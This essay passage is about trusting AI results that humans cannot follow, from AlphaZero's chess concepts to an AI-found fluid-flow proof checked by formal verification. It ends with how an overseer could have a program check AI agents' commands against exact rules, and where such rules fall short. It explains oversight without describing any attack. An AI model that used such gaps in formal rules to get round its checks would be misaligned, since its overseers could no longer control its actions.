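The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had a ready description of the concepts in words. They also had good reason to trust AlphaZero, because its game results show its strength. A model that recommends an economic policy, or a way to make its own successor safe, has no such record. The researchers also discarded any concept that the weaker network couldn't learn, so the method provides no evidence about knowledge that is too difficult to pass on.

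People can sometimes be certain that a mathematical answer is true without learning why. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The solution proves that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

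A computer has checked the proof. For this kind of check, someone writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. One such rule is that "A" and "if A, then B" together give "B". Applying these rules requires no understanding of fluids, and the program can check a million steps as strictly as ten. The check doesn't depend on whether the agents were honest, or whether any of them could accurately describe how they found the argument.

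People still have to trust the checking program and the basic assumptions, and make sure that the formal theorem states what they meant to ask. That is much less work than following the proof, but it requires care. The September theorem, for example, allows an outside force, so it would be wrong to read it as a result about a fluid left to itself. Mathematicians published a separate proof of that case in November. A checked proof may also leave a mathematician with no idea why the result holds or how to use the method on another problem.

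An overseer can use the same approach for any requirement that can be stated exactly. A company could require that no agent delete a backup unless a newer copy exists, and have a program check every command against this rule before it runs. The program would not need an explanation from the agent. But it would allow a deletion when the newer copy was damaged, unless the rule also required that copy to be intact. Nobody knows how to write a formal rule that an agent must act in the company's interest or give wise advice, so a program cannot check these requirements.
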